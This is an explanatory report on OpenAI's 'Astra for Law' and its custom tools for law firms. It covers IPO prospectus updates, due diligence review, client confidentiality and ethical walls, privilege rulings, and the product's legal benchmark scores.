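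The last row adds the $30 million already in the bank to the money left after the loan and factory, and divides the total by the monthly loss. A well-made spreadsheet can update the first five rows, and the last is simple arithmetic too. But the last row has more serious consequences for the text, because companies normally discuss in this section whether they have enough cash for the next 12 months. The draft contains the sentence "we believe our cash will meet our needs for at least the next 12 months", which was true at $16 but is false at $14. A search for "$16" would not find that sentence because it contains no price, so the tool has to recognise that the statement depends on the proceeds of the offering.

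Management could now postpone the factory, keep part of the loan or sell more shares. Each share brings in $13.02 after the banks' 7%, so the company would need to sell about 11.43 million to receive the original $145 million. It would then have 51.43 million shares in total instead of 50 million.

This affects the founder, who owns 25.5 million shares and does not plan to sell any. The founder would have held 51% of the company after the offering under the old plan, but would hold 49.6% under the new one. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq exempt a "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half the votes, from some of their rules, including the requirement that a majority of directors be independent. If the draft states that the company will rely on this exemption, it is now wrong. The lawyers have to rewrite the management section and at least one risk factor,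 and the company may need to find new directors.

Other figures must stay as they are. The filing might record that the board valued the shares at $16 when it granted options to employees in March, and changing that to $14 would make a true statement false. A tool that carries changes through a document therefore has to distinguish figures that depend on the new price from those that only happen to match the old one. It should also leave some decisions to people, such as the choice between the factory and the extra shares.

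Some of this is easy to check. A prospectus usually states how much a $1 change in the share price would alter the company's proceeds. For 10 million shares, that is $9.3 million after the banks' 7% fee. A $2 cut should therefore reduce the proceeds by $18.6 million, which matches the drop from $145.0 million to $126.4 million. Once the company decides to sell 11.43 million shares, the $9.3 million figure also has to change, to about $10.6 million.

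Ordinary code does this arithmetic more reliably than a language model. A sensible design would use code to calculate the figures and the model to find the sentences that depend on them, but it is unclear whether Cooley and OpenAI divided the work this way.

### Users and results at Cooley

It is also unclear how many people use GO Public, whether Cooley has released it to all its capital markets lawyers or is still testing it, and whether any company has filed an S-1 that the tool helped write. The warnings for management suggest that some of the tool's output reaches clients, but Cooley's lawyers could pass the warnings on without giving clients access to the tool. Cooley's capital markets lawyers work for investment banks as well as companies that sell shares, so they might also use GO Public to check a filing that another firm drafted.

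An IPO already has several checks that would catch some of the tool's mistakes. The auditors send the banks a "comfort letter", which covers many of the financial figures in the prospectus, and lawyers for the company and the banks read every draft. These checks are better at finding a wrong number than a sentence that has become untrue, such as the one about 12 months of cash. If GO Public finds those sentences reliably, it would do work that often falls to a tired lawyer the night before a filing. No one appears to have measured yet how often it finds them.

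Outsiders could measure some of this if Cooley named the offerings in which it used the tool. The SEC publishes S-1 filings and their amendments, so a researcher could look for passages that weren't updated after a change in price or share count, then compare Cooley's earlier offerings with its later ones. This would miss errors that lawyers corrected before filing. Sullivan & Cromwell's analyzer would be much harder to study this way because most negotiated contracts, and nearly all their earlier drafts, stay private.

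## How does the Ropes & Gray deal diligence system work?

Ropes & Gray, a law firm that does much of its work for private equity funds, is developing software with OpenAI to review a company's documents before a client buys the company. *Ropes & Gray develops OpenAI tool for deal diligence* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the tool follows the same steps as lawyers who review a data room, the online collection of documents that a seller opens to a buyer's lawyers. The firm aims to have the tool produce a report within hours, a job that takes a team of lawyers several days.

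### What lawyers do in due diligence

Someone who buys all the shares of a company gets its lawsuits, debts and bad contracts along with its business. The seller knows about these problems but the buyer may not, so the buyer's lawyers read the company's records before their client commits to the purchase. A problem they find can lower the price, add a term to the purchase agreement or end the deal.

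Datasite, which hosts data rooms for more than 16,000 deals a year, says their contents include contracts, board materials and financial statements. The lawyers usually divide the documents by subject, so one group reads customer contracts while another reads employment records. Sugue says the things they look for include litigation risks, consent requirements and change-of-control clauses, which give the other party rights if the company's owner changes. Senior lawyers then compare the notes, question the seller about gaps and write the report.

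Lawyers spend most of their time reading. A mid-sized company might put 1,200 contracts in its data room, averaging 25 pages each. At 40 pages an hour, reading all 30,000 pages would take 750 hours. Lawyers therefore agree with the client to read only the contracts above a certain value. If that leaves 480 contracts, the reading takes 300 hours, or three long days for ten lawyers, before anyone writes a report. The seller also keeps adding documents, some of which change the meaning of contracts the team has already read.

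The value limit saves time but can miss important terms in small contracts. A distribution agreement worth $40,000 a year, for example, could prohibit the company "and its affiliates" from selling competing products in Germany. After the purchase, those affiliates might include every other company the buyer controls.

### From the data room to the report

Sugue gives only an outline of how the tool works. She says it identifies risks, flags exceptions and brings critical issues to the lawyers' attention earlier. She describes the wider project as "agentic", so the model can probably choose which document to open next. The more detailed account below is an inference from what the task requires.

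The system first has to get the documents. Datasite has a partnership with OpenAI meant to let deal teams use data room material in the tools they already use, but Ropes & Gray may get the documents another way. Some files will be scans of old paper contracts, which the software has to convert to text before the model can search them.

A data room of 30,000 pages contains perhaps 12 million words, about 17 times the maximum input of GPT-6 Astra, so the system has to read the documents in parts and keep a record of what it has read. One sensible design would have the model fill in the same form for each document, with details such as the parties, the date, the governing law and any limits on transferring the contract. The software could then compare the forms and return to the full text where necessary.

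A simpler design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), would give the model only search results, as Astra for Law's legal index does. RAG suits legal research, where a few good authorities may settle the matter, but in due diligence the lawyers need every contract with a dangerous clause, including one worded so oddly that it ranks 300th in the search results. In an August announcement about Hebbia, whose document-review software it uses, Ropes & Gray (2025) claimed that Hebbia's product was more precise than "traditional RAG-based" platforms. The claim is promotional, but it shows that the firm was thinking about this weakness a year before the OpenAI project became public.

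Sending all 12 million words to plain GPT-6 Astra once would cost at least about $160 at the API price. The system could therefore afford to read even the $40,000 distribution agreement, which a human team would probably skip.

Next, the system has to identify what matters to this deal. Many contracts prohibit either party from transferring ("assigning") the contract without consent. If the buyer buys the company's assets, the seller has to assign the contracts, so the clause applies. If the buyer buys the company's shares, the same company remains the party to each contract, so an ordinary assignment clause usually doesn't apply.

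Mergers are less predictable. In *Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche* (2013), a Delaware court held that a merger in which the target company survived as a subsidiary did not assign the target's contracts. In *SQL Solutions v. Oracle* (1991), a federal court in California had reached the opposite result for a software licence. The system therefore needs information on both the structure of the deal and the law that governs each contract. Lawyers will have to enter the structure themselves, because a seller's data room may contain nothing on the buyer's plans.

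An exception is anything that differs from what the reviewer expects. For example, the report should list a contract that lets a customer leave when the company changes owners, but it doesn't need to list contracts with ordinary payment terms. A missing document can also be an exception, such as a side letter that a contract mentions but the seller never uploaded. A system that only summarised the uploaded files would overlook it.

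According to Sugue, Ropes & Gray wants to make early review more repeatable by building its own methodology into the tool. Associates reviewing different folders will have slightly different ideas of what is unusual, and a shared checklist should reduce those differences. Some variation will remain because a language model can give different answers for the same contract.

Each finding then needs a source that a lawyer can open at the right page. Ordinary code can check that a quotation appears there, but not that it supports the conclusion. Negative findings are harder to cite because no page in the data room proves that "the customer has not consented". For these, the system would need to list the folders it searched and any files it couldn't read.

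The tool produces what Sugue calls an "issue-level" report. Each entry brings together the information about one issue from different documents, which the lawyer would otherwise have to piece together from separate document summaries.

### A customer whose consent the buyer needs

An imaginary private equity fund wants to buy a maker of sterile packaging for $360 million. The company earns $30 million a year on revenue of $120 million, so the price is 12 times earnings. The fund would buy all the shares of the parent company, but a subsidiary signs the contracts with customers. Five documents in the data room are about the largest customer.

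| Document | Relevant content | Effect on the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Supply agreement, 2019 | Neither party may assign the contract without written consent | Probably none, because the fund is buying shares |
| Third amendment, 2023, in a folder about prices | Any direct or indirect change in control of the supplier counts as an assignment, and without consent the customer may leave on 60 days' notice | The purchase may need consent |
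| Group structure chart | The supplier is a subsidiary of the parent company | The purchase is an indirect change in control, so it does need consent |
| Sales report | The customer's own parent company appears as the source of 31% of revenue | The contract is worth $37.2 million a year |
| Letter, 2024 | The customer consented when the founder moved shares into a family trust | None, because the consent covered only that transfer |

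A lawyer who read only the 2019 agreement would see no problem. The system has to match the amendment to the agreement even though the seller filed them in different folders, use the structure chart to see why the word "indirect" matters, and recognise that the name in the sales report belongs to the customer's parent. The letter is most likely to cause a serious error, because it is a real consent from the right customer, and a system that matched only the subject could mark the issue as resolved.

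A good entry in the report would state that the purchase needs the consent of a customer responsible for 31% of revenue, and that without it the customer can leave after 60 days. It would cite paragraph 6 of the third amendment, the structure chart and the sales report, and explain why the 2024 letter doesn't help. It should separate the facts in the documents from the inference that the two customer names refer to the same business, so that a lawyer can check the match.

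Whether the customer would leave is a matter of judgment. If the contract contributes $9 million of the company's earnings, losing it would leave $21 million. At 12 times earnings, the company would then be worth $252 million, or $108 million less than the price. But hospitals and regulators may have approved devices in this exact packaging, and the customer might need two years to switch suppliers. It might prefer to use its right to get a discount. A 5% price cut would cost the company $1.86 million a year and lower its value by about $22 million at the same multiple.

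The lawyers must also decide how to ask. The seller may not want customers to know that the company is for sale, and the fund has probably signed a confidentiality agreement that bars it from contacting them. The fund could insist on a right to walk away if the customer refuses, but in an auction the seller may prefer a slightly lower bid without that condition. The fund's lawyers need to know how many rival bidders there are and how badly the fund wants the company, neither of which is in the data room.

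Speed saves fees, but it also gives the lawyers time to act on what they find. If bids are due in ten days and the lawyers learn about the amendment on the first day, they have time to persuade the seller to approach the customer, whereas by the eighth the fund may have to guess. Julie Jones, who chairs Ropes & Gray, made a similar point in general terms in Sugue's publication, saying the goal is to use the lawyers' experience "earlier in the process".

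### Was the tool finished?

Accounts from the week after the launch differ on whether the system was finished. Taylor wrote on 24 September that OpenAI "has already developed custom applications", which could suggest that every firm's tool was complete. A day later, Sugue described Ropes & Gray's system as still "being built" and reported that the firm had not disclosed when it would be deployed.

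Sugue's account is the better evidence because it covers only this tool, while Taylor was writing about OpenAI's work with law firms in general. Riley's wording on launch day also fits Sugue's account. He wrote that OpenAI's engineers "have also been building" tools and that Sullivan & Cromwell "has" an analyzer, but for Ropes & Gray he wrote only that "the work went into deal diligence". Sugue's and Taylor's accounts are compatible if an early version was already running. The short description published with Sugue's article mentions the firm and OpenAI testing the AI, so in September Ropes & Gray probably had something to test but had not yet put it into general use.

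Sugue reports that the firm's strategy is to use several AI tools together rather than depend on this one system. Jones had described this approach the year before. In an October summary of a Bloomberg Law interview, Ropes & Gray (2025) quoted her as saying that the firm picks the best tools and develops "bespoke adaptations", and that its lawyers are "in a way, systems integrators for our clients". The OpenAI project goes further than adapting a product, since the firm calls the result proprietary.

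### Hours instead of days

The promised speed is a design goal, and Sugue reports no measured result. The speed also depends on whether the firm counts the time lawyers spend on review. Software might produce a draft report in four hours, but the firm requires lawyers to oversee the output, and the client can't rely on the draft until the lawyers have checked it.

The comparison with "several days of manual review" probably overstates the tool's benefit as well. Ropes & Gray's deal teams were already using Hebbia's software in 2025 to find key provisions in large document sets. Even its summer associates, law students working at the firm for a few weeks, used AI for contract review and due diligence, according to Law360's *For Summer Associate AI, Ropes & Gray Rethinks The Cloud*. A fair test would compare the new system with lawyers using the tools they already had.

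Such a test would have to measure missed issues, false alarms and the time lawyers spend checking. Suppose the 1,200 contracts contain 40 issues that matter, and the system reports 90 findings, of which 36 are real. It has missed 4 issues and raised 54 false alarms. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to check each finding, the checking takes 30 hours, far less than the 300 hours of reading in the earlier example.

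The four missed issues are the bigger problem. If the system's findings involve 200 contracts, another 1,000 have no warning. Lawyers could read 200 of those at random, but that would take 125 hours and use up much of the time saved. Even if they found no missed issues, some could remain. If 13 of the 1,000 contracts contained one, a random sample of 200 would include none of those 13 about one time in twenty.

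A firm could do this sampling while testing the system, then stop once it trusted the results. Artificial Lawyer argued in September that legal AI has limited use on its own below a level of reliability that is hard to define, and becomes extremely powerful above it. This fits due diligence well, because the system saves lawyers little time if they still feel they must reread the contracts themselves, however quickly it writes the report.

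Counting every miss equally would be misleading too. Missing paragraph 6 of the third amendment could cost the fund $108 million, while missing a late fee in an office lease might cost a few hundred dollars. If the firm tests the system on completed deals, it can't use the original team's report as the answer key, because the team will have missed things too. Senior lawyers would need to recheck the documents wherever the system's report and the team's disagree, and read a sample of contracts in which neither found a problem.

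## How is confidential client work protected?

OpenAI's protections for law firms limit what the company stores and what its staff can read. A separate risk is that a tool could show one client's secrets to lawyers at the same firm who work for another client. Latham & Watkins is working with OpenAI on that problem.

### Why client files need special treatment

A law firm's most sensitive information belongs to its clients, so the firm can't decide alone to take risks with it, as an ordinary company can with most of its own data. American lawyers must keep confidential almost everything they learn while representing a client, even after the work ends. California's State Bar Act requires lawyers to preserve client secrets "at their own peril", according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 574*.

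In 2024 the American Bar Association's ethics committee applied the duty of confidentiality to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and said that a standard sentence in the firm's engagement letter would not be enough.

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to hand over confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, even when an opponent or a court demands them. A client who shares those communications with a third party usually loses the privilege. Lawyers can still use an email provider, because the provider only carries and stores messages that both sides expect to stay private. Whether an AI service counts as that kind of provider depends partly on what its terms let the company do with users' text.

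Large firms also have clients whose interests conflict. Intapp's *What does AI governance have to do with your ethical wall programs?* describes the classic case of a lawyer who joins from another firm, bringing a conflict. The new firm puts up an ethical wall, which keeps that lawyer out of the relevant files and discussions and records the separation. Intapp sells software for this purpose, but its description matches ordinary practice.

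Many corporate clients send their law firms "outside counsel guidelines", which set conditions on billing, staffing and security. Some of these guidelines now also restrict AI. A client might prohibit generative AI on its matters without written approval, or allow it for research but not for reading its contracts.

### What the Trusted Access Program promises

Riley reports that, for eligible firms, the API comes with zero data retention and "ChatGPT Enterprise usage is excluded from human review by default". He does not explain what makes a firm eligible, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the criteria. A small firm therefore can't tell whether eligibility depends on meeting a security standard, signing a particular contract or being a customer OpenAI wants.

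OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published a month before the legal launch, defines the first protection. OpenAI does not keep an eligible API customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing the request, and its staff cannot review them. The one stated exception is images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for manual review and reporting. This exception would rarely affect work on a merger, but it could affect a firm searching employees' devices during an internal investigation.

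Zero data retention was already available to other eligible API customers. Its main value to lawyers is that OpenAI cannot leak a document it no longer has, or surrender it to a court. In 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero data retention. Enterprise conversations were outside the order's scope, and OpenAI had no data to preserve for customers with zero data retention.

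The promise covers only OpenAI's copy. If a firm uses Harvey, Harvey may also store the text under its own contract with the firm. The firm will usually keep the document and the answer too.

OpenAI is also changing how it checks API use for abuse. Its existing checks examine each request separately, so they can miss a harmful plan spread over many requests. The new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related requests, which requires storing the earlier ones. For customers with zero data retention, that content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, though the customer can share more to appeal. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* dates the start of the rollout to 22 September 2026, five days after the launch of Astra for Law. A firm that adopts this arrangement would hold a new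 store of client material, which it would need to protect as carefully as the original files.

### Which protection applied at launch?

Firms could not yet reach Astra for Law through the API at launch, so zero data retention did not cover their use of it.

| Use | Status at launch | Protection for eligible firms |
|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law in ChatGPT Enterprise | Available to selected firms | No human review by default |
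| Astra for Law in Codex | Available to selected firms | Probably the same if the lawyer signs in through the firm's Enterprise account |
| Astra for Law through the API | No release date | Zero data retention |
| Custom firm tools on ChatGPT Enterprise | Finished or in development | Probably no human review by default |

A conversation can be stored even if nobody reads it. ChatGPT Enterprise normally stores conversations so that users can return to them, and the customer's administrators set how long it keeps them. A lawyer who asks Astra for Law about a secret merger on Monday can reopen the answer on Thursday because OpenAI's systems still hold the text. Press summaries that mention "zero data retention" without "on the API" could easily lead a client to believe that the text isn't stored.

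OpenAI also does not train its models on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in. This rule already covered ChatGPT Enterprise and is separate from the Trusted Access Program.

### What "by default" leaves open

It is unclear from Riley's phrase who can change the default setting. If only the firm's administrators can, the firm controls it, but should still check it and restrict who can alter it. If OpenAI can make exceptions, the firm needs to know when.

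The most likely exception is suspected misuse. The Illinois ARDC, which investigates complaints against Illinois lawyers, warns that AI providers often keep abuse-monitoring logs for about 30 days, even when a customer has set the model's data retention to zero. Human moderators may read those logs. The warning is about AI providers in general, and OpenAI's definition of zero data retention is stricter because it rules out staff review. But there seems to be no equally precise public definition of the exclusion in ChatGPT Enterprise.

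Lawyers have more reason than most customers to worry about this because their legitimate work often describes crimes. Suppose a hospital hires a firm after a cyberattack, and an associate asks Astra for Law to explain some of the attackers' code and the hospital's duty to notify patients. An automated check could mistake the request for an attempt to write malware. Under zero data retention, OpenAI's staff would learn the type of alert but could not read the code or the question. It is unclear whether such an alert would override the default in ChatGPT Enterprise.

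If an answer fails to load and the associate asks OpenAI for help, an engineer might need to see the conversation. A court order could also require access. A firm can settle most of this in its contract by listing the exceptions, requiring notice before anyone reads a conversation, and preventing OpenAI from changing the default without the firm's agreement. The five firms may have negotiated such terms, but their contracts are private.

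### How a search could breach an ethical wall

None of OpenAI's promises would stop a badly designed tool from leaking secrets within a firm. The private equity fund in the due diligence example, for instance, plans to offer $360 million for the packaging company, or 12 times its annual earnings of $30 million. A second fund also wants the company. Both funds are clients of the same law firm, and both have agreed in writing that separate teams may represent them behind an ethical wall.

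The second fund's lawyers save a draft offer of $372 million in the firm's document system. The next morning, a lawyer for the first fund asks the firm's AI tool what buyers have recently offered for medical packaging companies. The tool searches every document the firm has. The draft offer matches the question almost perfectly, so it ranks first, and the software adds it to the model's input. The model answers that recent offers range from 10 to 12.4 times earnings, with the latest at the top of the range.

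The lawyer has not opened a forbidden file and might never find out where the 12.4 figure came from. The answer may not name the second fund, but it still reveals that fund's price, which is 12.4 times $30 million, or $372 million. If the first fund raises its offer to $373 million on this advice, the second could lose the company because its own law firm leaked its price.

This happens when the tool has wider access than the person using it. LearnFormula's *Breaching the Barrier* calls such a tool a "super user" and advises firms to disconnect it immediately. Telling the model to keep walled matters secret is a poor substitute for removing the access, because the $372 million figure would still be in the model's input and the model could inadvertently disclose it by using it.

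The safer method is to apply permissions before the search. When the lawyer signs in, the software gets a list of the matters this lawyer may open. It leaves all other matters out of the search, so the draft offer never reaches the model. The lawyer gets an answer based on public deals and the first team's files.

A firm could instead search everything and remove forbidden documents before the model sees them. This keeps the price out of the answer, but it works less well. If seven of the ten best results are behind the wall, the model has only three left. A message such as "seven results hidden" would also suggest to the lawyer that a colleague is working on a similar deal.

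Even permissions applied before the search can fail if they are out of date. If the firm puts up the wall at 10 a.m. but the search index copies permissions from the document system only at midnight, the tool would follow the old list for 14 hours. Intapp says AI agents can reach several of a firm's systems before its ethical walls have updated across all of them. Harvey argues that agents make the problem much harder because they work for long periods, keep context between sessions and use firms' document systems. The problem is real, though both companies profit from firms' concern about it.

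Confidential information can also leak through summaries and drafts. If an agent summarises the second fund's offer and saves the summary in a shared folder, the wall around the original does not automatically cover the summary. Similarly, if a tool like Sullivan & Cromwell's uses precedent agreements to propose a redline, an unusual concession in it could reveal what an earlier client accepted. Removing the names helps, but may not be enough if only one company in an industry has ever agreed to such a term.

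### What is Latham & Watkins designing?

Riley describes Latham's project as "governance design" for information permissions, ethical walls and client instructions. Latham was already working on part of this well before the project became public. Latham & Watkins' *Senior Manager of AI Governance* (2025), a job description from that January, makes the manager responsible for the firm's AI governance framework. The manager works with the firm's general counsel and security team to track and respond to AI terms in clients' guidelines and questionnaires.

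Information permissions and ethical walls both control which people can see a file, so a tool can enforce them by copying the lawyer's own access. Copying access is not enough to enforce client instructions. The bank that prohibits generative AI still expects its lawyers to read its files, so a tool that relied on their permissions would send the bank's documents to the model against its instructions.

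The software must check both whether a lawyer may open a document and whether the client allows AI to process it. The client's permission can depend on the task. If a client permits AI for legal research but not contract review, Astra for Law could answer a general question about Delaware law for that client but would have to reject an uploaded contract.

Someone has to turn those instructions into settings. Guidelines are often long, each client words them differently, and a phrase like "no client data in AI systems" is ambiguous. It might prohibit only sending documents to a chatbot, or it might also prohibit including them in the search index, which processes documents before anyone asks a question. A language model could suggest how to classify each set of guidelines, but a lawyer should confirm the classification with the client where the wording is unclear.

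The firm also has to oversee the system once it is running. A useful record would show who asked a question, which documents the tool retrieved and which permissions applied at the time. Without it, the firm in the auction example could not tell whether the 12.4 figure came from a public deal or the other team's draft. Zero data retention makes the firm's own record more important because OpenAI would have no copy. But the record would contain client secrets, so the ethical walls would have to cover it too, and the firm would need people outside both deal teams to inspect it.

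Neither Latham nor OpenAI appears to have published a finished design. It is unclear whether they are producing software, a set of rules for administrators or advice for other firms, and whether anyone has tested the result by trying to get information across a wall. The firm could run such a test fairly easily by putting invented documents containing distinctive numbers behind a wall, then having lawyers on the other side ask hundreds of questions designed to reveal the numbers.

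### Professional rules in 2026

California's legislature passed SB 574, a bill on lawyers' use of generative AI, in late August. California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) reported on 3 September that the bill had gone to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had until the end of that month to sign or veto it. Lawyers should check whether it became law before relying on its terms.

SB 574 prohibits lawyers from entering confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a "public generative artificial intelligence system", according to JD Supra's *California Senate Passes SB 574 to Regulate Lawyers’ Use of AI*. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* confirms that this clause stayed in the final bill. It covers even ordinary details such as a witness's address or telephone number. Daily Journal's *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass Senate, head to Assembly*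 points out that using only facts from the case file would therefore be no defence.

The bill's effect depends on what "public" means. If it means a service that anyone can join, the term covers a personal ChatGPT account but not a firm's ChatGPT Enterprise workspace. If it means a system whose operator can read what users enter, the exceptions to OpenAI's review default matter. The first reading seems more natural, and the bill would then allow client work in Astra for Law but not in an associate's personal account.

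California Courts Newsroom reports that the bill also requires lawyers to disclose their use of AI in court documents, but the law firm Wiley's summary, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, does not list that requirement. The final wording, quoted by Farella Braun + Martel, requires the lawyer responsible for a court filing to personally read and verify every citation in it. Astra for Law's links to real opinions would save time, but lawyers would still have to do this reading themselves.

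Firms also have to supervise their lawyers' use of these tools. In most states, professional conduct rules require a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers and staff follow the rules, and those efforts extend to outside services. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's SB 574* reports that a State Bar committee in California proposed changes in 2026 that would explicitly address generative AI. Intapp, however, describes a comment to the supervision rule as already amended to require explicit AI policies at firms.

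### Can AI use cost a client its privilege?

Two federal rulings from February 2026 reached different results. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York considered documents that a fraud defendant created with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and then gave to his lawyers. Rakoff held that privilege did not protect them because Claude was not a lawyer, the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' text and disclose it to others, including the government. He also rejected protection under the work product doctrine, which covers material prepared for litigation.

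In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan ruled that a plaintiff representing herself did not have to hand over material about her use of AI tools. He treated the material as work product, which usually loses its protection when it is disclosed to an opponent. He reasoned that ChatGPT was a tool, not a person, so using it did not disclose her work to her opponent. Attorney-client privilege is easier to lose, because disclosure to almost any outsider can end it.

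Neither case involved a law firm using a business service with contractual limits on storage and review. *Heppner* still helps such firms, because two of Rakoff's main reasons would be much weaker when a lawyer chooses the tool and its terms support an expectation of confidentiality. Rakoff suggested that the result might have been different if the defendant's lawyers had directed him to use Claude. However, a judge in a later case could look closely at exceptions to the human review default.

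The New York City Bar Association's AI task force examined these issues in a report on privilege and work product. According to Feedbagel's *NYC Bar Association Report Examines AI's Impact on Attorney-Client Privilege and Privacy*, the report considers how model training, use of the tools and providers' privacy policies affect both protections. Black (2026) wrote in August in *NYC Bar provides roadmap for navigating AI privilege issues* that the report gives practical guidance to lawyers and judges and advises lawyers to raise the subject with clients early. That advice fits *Heppner*, where the client created the problem before his lawyers were involved. Even if a firm chooses the strictest settings for Astra for Law, a client may still put the privilege at risk by pasting the firm's memorandum into a personal chatbot account for a simpler explanation.

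## How well does Astra for Law perform on legal work?

Astra for Law does better on legal tests than the general model it is built on, but it still misses something on many tasks. In September it gave complete answers to 54% of a set of legal research questions. The November update ranks first on a harder test of legal documents, but with a score of only 20.8%. Neither test used the tools that OpenAI's engineers built for individual firms.

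### The launch test

OpenAI's launch test used 200 questions from Legal Research Bench, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) made by the testing company Vals AI. Practising lawyers wrote the questions, which are all about US law. Astra for Law passed what Riley calls the "overall correctness check" on 54% of its answers, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with web search. Both systems ran at their highest reasoning effort, the setting that lets a model work longest before it answers.

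A sample question in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) concerns a Virginia trucking company that chose two refrigerated trailers and leased them from a finance company, which bought them for that purpose. Both trailers' compressors failed after four months, and the manufacturer, which had promised to repair them, went bankrupt. The trucking company has stopped paying rent. A good answer has to identify the contract as a "finance lease", which under Virginia's commercial code obliges the trucking company to keep paying even though the trailers don't work, and explain whether the finance company is responsible for the defects, which it generally isn't.

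Each question comes with a list of 1 to 31 points, about nine on average, that a correct answer must contain. Under the benchmark's "all-pass" rule, an answer that misses one point gets no credit. Drozdov, Chen, Nashold and colleagues (2026), who describe the method in a paper also called *Legal Research Bench*, add that every authority an answer cites must check out. They argue that partial credit is misleading in legal research because a single missed exception or outdated rule can change the conclusion. The "overall correctness check" in the launch test is presumably this all-pass rule.

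All-pass marking turns small differences in accuracy into large differences in score. If a system gets each point right 91% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass a ten-point question 39% of the time. At 94% per point, it will pass 54% of the time. Real mistakes tend to come in clusters, so these percentages are not estimates of either system's accuracy. But a lawyer reading a few answers from each system might not notice much difference.

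### How certain is the gain?

Astra for Law led by 15.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 40%. With only 200 questions, some of that lead could be luck in which questions were included. The 95% margin of error is about 7 points either way for both scores, 54% and 38.7%. If the two scores were independent, the margin for the difference would be 9.7 points, and the true gain would probably be between 6 and 25 points.

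The margin of error is probably narrower, because both systems answered the same questions and an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. If, for example, Astra for Law alone passed 46 questions, the plain model alone passed 15, and they had the same result on the other 139, the likely range for the difference between their scores would be about 8 to 23 points.

The lower score, 38.7%, can't have come from a single run of all 200 questions, because 38.7% of 200 is 77.4. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, or left out a question, since 77 out of 199 rounds to 38.7%.

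The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the design of the test is a stronger reason for doubt. OpenAI tested its own product, using the benchmark's validation set, which Vals AI licenses to other companies. For its own rankings, Vals AI uses a separate set of 208 questions that it keeps private so that developers can't tune their systems to them. A developer with the validation set could try ten versions of its system's instructions and keep the one with the highest score. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but a result on the private questions would be stronger evidence.

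The grader is a language model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4. Vals AI found that it agreed with the majority view of three human experts 87.4% of the time, compared with an average of 83.4% for individual human experts. But all-pass marking also magnifies the grader's mistakes. If it wrongly rejected one point in fifty, a perfect answer to a ten-point question would fail about 18% of the time.

Riley also reports that Astra for Law found 24% more reference cases on case-law questions. These are presumably the decisions that the benchmark's lawyers had marked as relevant. OpenAI used another, audited set to test whether the system could find the right passage within the right opinion, and there the gain was up to 54%, a figure unrelated to the 54% pass rate. "Up to" suggests that this was the best of several comparisons. It is hard to know how much either gain would help a lawyer without the starting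 numbers. For example, a 24% gain could be a rise from 50 cases in 100 to 62, or from 25 to 31.

### Other models on the same benchmark

Vals AI's ranking of 5 November 2026 shows how general models did on the private questions, but it does not include Astra for Law. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 55.77%, or 116 of the 208. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were each one question behind. GPT-6 Astra was 36th, with 39.42%.

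Vals AI gives every model the same research tools, including web search and a search of CourtListener, the database that supplies the case law in Astra for Law's index. With these tools, GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same as the 38.7% it scored in OpenAI's test with web search alone. The two tests used different questions, but Vals AI divided the questions so that the sets would match in subject and difficulty. Access to CourtListener by itself therefore seems to have helped GPT-6 Astra little. Astra for Law's advantage more likely comes from better searching, the statutes and regulations in its index, or its instructions.

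The ranking also makes the launch result look less exceptional. A score of 54% would have put Astra for Law close to the leaders, but several general models reached that level without OpenAI's legal additions. Some were far cheaper to run. Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost $0.59 per question and took about five minutes, compared with $10.58 and 25 minutes for plain GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra did worse than an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 48.08%. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work in 55 fields, GPT-6 Astra did better, scoring 59.3% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 53.6%, according to Artificial Lawyer. GPT-5.6 Sol used about five times as many tokens per legal question and took three times as long, so it may have done better on those questions because it kept researching after GPT-6 Astra stopped. Whatever the reason, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI chose for comparison at the launch, was a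 fairly weak legal researcher.

Results also vary widely by subject. Plain GPT-6 Astra passed 77% of the health law questions, 33% of those on business and commercial law, and 18% of those on family law. The business questions are the closest to the five firms' main work, but there are only 43 of them.

The models did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions. Across all the models, 20.7% of answers to these questions passed, compared with 28.4% overall. In the earlier non-compete example, the model similarly had to work out that a California Supreme Court decision outranked older federal ones. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were only slightly harder than average. Lawyers probably care more about whether Astra for Law's instructions help it weigh conflicting authorities than about its overall score, but neither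 OpenAI's 54% nor Vals AI's ranking measures that.

### The November version

OpenAI has since replaced the version that received the September scores. It called the 17 November update "first" on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal documents, and a "top performer" on LAB: USCL and Vals AI's Legal Research Bench. "Top performer" could mean a tie, or second or third place. To lead Vals AI's early November ranking outright, the new version would need to pass at least 117 of the 208 private questions, or 56.25%.

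LAB: USCL tests brief writing. A brief is a written argument for a court, so this test is closer to litigation than to the contract and deal work that the custom tools do. Harvey, a legal software company, developed the test with a partner called Grubel.

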